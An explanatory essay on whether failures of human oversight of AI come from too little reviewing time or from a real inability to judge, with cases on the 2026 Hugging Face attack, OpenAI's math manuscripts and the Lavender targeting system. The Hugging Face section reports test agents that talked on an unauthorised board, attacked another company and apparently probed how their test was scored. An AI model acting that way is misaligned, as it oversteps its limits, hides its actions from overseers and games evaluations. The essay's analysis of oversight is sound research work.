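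Some researchers separate the two. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls human mistakes caused by a lack of time, attention or care "tractable". It calls people's poor judgement of difficult tasks "fundamental", because such judgement persists "even given perfect information and extended time". But in the same discussion it adds that evaluators may be unable in practice to do the extensive research a verdict requires, which is again a shortage of time.

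*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates the two failures more strictly. It assumes people have methods good enough to decide whether any given action is acceptable, and argues that applying them to every action of a very powerful AI would still cost too much. Limited checking would probably prevent harm in the average case but could miss rare, serious failures. Developers are therefore starting to delegate the checking to AI judges, which are cheaper but less accurate.

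### Why they look alike

A new AI model is often faster, cheaper and more capable than the last one. Suppose a regulator's error rate rises from 5% to 15% in the year after a release. Each inspector could have twice as many reports to read, or each report could be harder to judge, and the error rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Both failures also tend to end with people approving things they haven't really examined. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. The study found that as AI agents prove useful, the people in charge review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. These people may have both the time and the ability to check, but have stopped doing so.

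Records rarely show why a reviewer approved a change. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, a click on "approve" looked the same whether the reviewer was too busy to read the change, trusted the AI because it had been right fifty times before, or read the change twice without understanding it. Bollinger and colleagues suggest monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does, which would help. Asking reviewers may help less, because they probably find it easier to tell a manager that they ran out of time than that they can no longer follow the work.

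The third reason is money. If an institution can afford only twelve minutes to review each piece of output, it will miss a fault that would take a week to find just as surely as one that nobody could ever find.

### Oversight that costs too much and oversight that no budget could buy

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post of 6 July 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people who neglect this last point make mistakes about what scalable oversight is for. He says that people usually picture an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans can't understand. He accepts that this matters, but thinks a different situation is more central. In it, people could eventually understand any one of the AI's actions, but there are too many for them to spend long enough on each. The main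 purpose of scalable oversight is then to get better judgement for the same amount of human time, or equally good judgement for less.

One reader asked what it would mean to understand a single action, such as a left turn by an AI solving a maze. The answer in the comments was that people need to understand an action only well enough to know how good it was. For the maze, it is probably enough to see where the AI ends up and how long it took. To judge a change to a computer program, a reviewer has to understand more, including parts of the existing code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change, and then decide whether the change introduces a security hole.

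Limited review time hides the difference between the two failures. In an invented example, a company has 200,000 hours of reviewers' time a year for a million AI actions, or 12 minutes each. One action contains a flaw that takes 40 hours to find, another has one that would take 300,000 hours, and a third has one that nobody could find with present knowledge. After 12 minutes on each, the reviewers have found none of the flaws and approve all three actions.

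If the company instead examines one action in 200, it can spend 40 hours on each. That is enough to find the 40-hour flaw, if the flawed action is in the sample. The other two flaws still look alike, because the company would use up its budget before finding the 300,000-hour flaw. This is why Shlegeris says that the distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions. If checking an action would cost more than the entire project, it makes no difference whether the check is unaffordable or impossible.

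He thinks the distinction matters a great deal in practice because no company will spend anything close to its whole budget on reviewing one action. It will set a budget per action, and that budget will determine how subtle a flaw its reviewers can find. He also expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape notice if the project's whole budget went into examining it, but very plausible that it would on the budget the review actually gets.

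One suggestion for research is to find out how much feedback very capable models need in training. If they learn from fewer examples, the company above could buy 10,000 verdicts at 20 hours each instead of a million at 12 minutes each, and train its model on much more careful judgements. Another suggestion is to measure how the quality of people's oversight changes with the resources they get, for instance when they search code for hidden backdoors. Shlegeris also wants researchers to stop assuming that they could never judge the output. More often, they will be able to judge a few examples slowly and at great expense, much as they can already find ways around a model's safety training but need a long time to find each one.

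Shlegeris's argument is most convincing for work like software, where spending enough hours usually settles the question. It is weaker where more labour wouldn't help. For example, no budget could show this year what a pension reform will do over the next 40 years. A commenter who had published on AI debate agreed with Shlegeris but pointed to obfuscated arguments as a case where the difficulty is not only the amount of work. The argument also assumes that AI is not much smarter than its overseers, which is a less safe assumption in 2026 than it was in 2024.

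Fewer outputs also count as impossible to evaluate under Shlegeris's test than under a particular regulator's accuracy ceiling, because a whole project's budget could pay for training and new tools as well as more hours. An agency may be unable to judge an output no matter how long it spends, even if a company with a billion dollars could learn to judge it.

The post ends with a smaller distinction that helps diagnose a shortage of time. For a given quality of verdict, *throughput* is too low if the budget doesn't buy enough verdicts, and *latency* is too high if the verdicts arrive too late. The licensing office with its growing backlog has a throughput problem, and the employee who couldn't stop the false invoices in time had a latency problem. Shlegeris adds that latency is a problem even when nothing goes wrong, since AI agents may stand idle while a person reviews a risky action, and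 some kinds of training work worse when feedback comes late.

### Four questions

Four questions help to tell the two failures apart:

| Question | Points to a speed mismatch | Points to a loss of evaluability |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same overseers judge correctly with ample time? | Their accuracy rises to the level the case requires | It levels off below that level |
| Do independent experts converge as they study longer? | They disagree less and less | They go on disagreeing |
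| Do overseers catch planted errors? | They catch them when they have longer | They miss them however long they have |
| Does an outcome or a formal check exist? | Yes, but it comes late or people haven't applied it yet | No, or it measures something else |

A test of the question about ample time has to keep the same overseers and tools. If a better team succeeds, that shows only that the institution could hire one. Somebody also has to know the right answers, as in the experiments on human judgement.

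Watching whether experts converge doesn't require an answer key. If two reviewers must each say "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and each is independently right with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

In the earlier example, reviewers of output A went from 60% accuracy to 92% when they had ten times as long. Two such reviewers would have agreed 52% of the time at first and 85% later. Accuracy on output B rose only from 60% to 65%, so agreement would have gone from 52% to about 55%. An agency could see this difference in agreement without knowing which verdicts were correct.

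Agreement can mislead, though. Experts who learned from the same textbook or rely on the same company report may make the same mistake. The formula also gives 85% agreement for reviewers who are right only 8% of the time, because two people fooled by the same argument will usually agree. Reviewers can do worse than chance, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did after RLHF. If reviewers agree more and more but still miss errors planted as a test, they are probably converging on the wrong answer.

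The fourth question is often the quickest to answer. A program that crashes, a patient who recovers or a proof that a computer verifies can settle a matter that experts could argue about for years. But the check has to measure what the overseers care about, and it has to come before the harm. Leaded petrol eventually produced clear results, but only after it had done harm.

It also helps to first split a case into separate judgements, such as whether an attack was wrong, who carried it out and why, because people may be able to make only some of them.

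### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. By then METR had found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

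This looks like a speed mismatch. With the records and six weeks, investigators could reconstruct who had done what, and breaking into another company's systems was obviously wrong. The main problem was latency, because the attack was over well before OpenAI traced it. Throughput may have mattered too. Reading all 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours. An alarm that reported only that the board existed would have taken far less time to review.

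METR was more cautious about the agents' reasons. Its best explanation was that they were trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. This is harder to confirm than a count of messages, and more weeks with the same logs might not have confirmed it.

Incidents like this one don't establish that speed is usually the problem. People investigate the failures they notice, and they are most likely to notice failures whose harm they can recognise. If an agent did damage that nobody knew how to assess, there would be no incident timeline to study.

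### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release is a good test of the four questions because mathematicians received a large amount of very difficult work on a single day.

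Some of the manuscripts came with machine-checkable proofs in the Lean language. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) put the number at 162 of the 722, or 22%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had such a proof. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 42% is about 156, so the two figures may describe nearly the same set of proofs.

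The work therefore falls into three groups, if one adds a proof that OpenAI announced later and has not shown to the public:

| | What has checked it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Results with a Lean proof | A computer, step by step | Whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper |
| Results without one | Specialists, for some of the papers | Potentially every step |
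| The unpublished Yang–Mills proof | A committee that OpenAI has asked to look at it | Everything, once they can read it |

For the results with a Lean proof, there is a fast formal check, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that it has limits. A Lean file can add its own assumptions or contain a placeholder that lets an unproved step through. A reader has to look for these and check that the formal statement matches the paper.

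On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the computer had verified a different argument from the one mathematicians were reading. The team published its finding four weeks later, on 6 October, so people could detect this kind of mismatch once they had time to look.

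For the results without a Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the arguments themselves. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals within two days. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others because of problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae says that experts detected the serious error.

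If people found these errors, they are well able to judge at least some of the manuscripts. If OpenAI's own models found them, that would be weaker evidence of people's ability to judge the work. The figure of 17 papers out of 722 counts only those with errors that somebody had found and corrected after a day, so it is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs that no computer has checked.

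Much of the difficulty is clearly a shortage of reviewing time. Actu Alt Plus counted 560 manuscripts without a Lean proof. If each took a specialist 100 hours to read, 100 specialists working full time would need 14 weeks to read them all. Mathematicians have other work, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results normally need months or years of review. Seven weeks after the release, it was too early to say whether experts were coming to agree about most of these papers.

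There are also hints of a loss of evaluability. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, he said that as a journal reviewer he would have rejected it at once. Lee then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the most striking results, and its output called the result a serious hallucination. This doesn't show that the result is false, but a reader who can't follow the proof has no good way to choose between the AI that wrote it and the AI that dismissed it. Wentworth's medieval lord is in roughly the same position with his two advisers.

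A specialist who gives up on a badly written paper may still be able to judge a clearer version, so bad writing shouldn't count as a loss of evaluability until somebody has tried to improve it. OpenAI says that future publications will explain their results better, and it plans to add more Lean proofs. If specialists recorded their verdicts on 50 manuscripts after a week and again after two months, later Lean proofs would show how often they had been right each time. That would answer the question about ample time, at least for the manuscripts that turn out to be correct. For an incorrect one, somebody would have to find the mistake or prove the opposite.

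The Yang–Mills result is different because outside mathematicians can't read the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct". Other mathematicians' inability to judge the proof is therefore not evidence about their speed or ability. Before diagnosing a failure of oversight, one should check that the overseers can see the work.

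### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender, which they said the army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the interviews, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

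If the accounts are accurate, the speed mismatch was severe. The 10% figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred targets, so officers who took longer could find mistakes that nobody would find in 20 seconds. An officer who approves 60 targets a day at that pace spends 20 minutes on them. At two hours each, they would take 120 hours, a full day's work for 15 officers.

More time would probably not have been enough. The manual check could only compare the system's verdicts with what the army already knew. Suppose a man has given his phone to his brother, but the records still connect the phone with the man. An officer who studies those records for a week may make the same mistake as the AI. After a strike, the army may have no reliable way to find out who the dead man was, so it wouldn't learn from the error.

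In an invented version of the case, six of the 60 targets are civilians. Given two hours per target, the officers recognise four of them as civilians. They would not recognise the other two even with extra days, because the records are misleading. A longer review would therefore save four people, but protecting the other two would require better evidence or a rule against approving any strike on records of that kind alone. An inquiry that blamed only haste would overlook the misleading records, while blaming only the AI's opacity might leave the 20-second approvals in place.

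How close someone must be to an armed group to count as a member is a separate problem. It is a legal and moral question about the standard, and the officers could disagree about it even with unlimited time and evidence.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose an agency spends a year reviewing an AI system that decides which hospital patients doctors see first, but nobody on its staff can assess whether the system is safe. The extra time doesn't improve the agency's judgement. If the system is good, patients go without it for a year. If it is bad, the agency may approve it anyway, and hospitals will trust the approval more because the review took so long.

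The opposite mistake is to treat a shortage of time as an inability to judge. In the earlier software firm example, 310 code changes arrived each day and reviewers could check 150. If the firm concluded that AI-written code was beyond human judgement, and spent two years developing new evaluation tools instead of hiring reviewers, about 77,000 changes would go unread in the meantime (160 a day for 480 working days). Some might contain faults that any programmer would spot in ten minutes. The firm might also hand all its reviewing to AI because people seemed to have nothing to contribute, and after a few years without practice its reviewers might lose the skill.

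Overseers who wrongly think they can't judge may also reject good work. A journal that refused every AI-written proof as incomprehensible would lose the correct ones, including any that its reviewers could have checked in a month.

It is hard to say which mistake is worse in general. Needless research does the most harm when a large backlog contains faults that people would recognise, and a useless delay does the most harm when the product would have saved lives. But a trial on a small sample is a small burden compared with either. If an agency gives its reviewers 20 hours for each of 50 outputs, some with planted faults, the trial takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. If accuracy rises enough, the agency should hire more people or ask for more time. If accuracy hardly rises, the money is better spent on training and tools, and until those are ready the agency has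 to decide whether to allow outputs that it can't judge.

Many agencies will get a mixed result, as in the targeting case, and will need both. If Bodkin and colleagues are right that volume will overwhelm people before difficulty does, extra reading time should help with most of the sample for now. But a sample of 50 is unlikely to include a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, so a good result from such a trial is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen.
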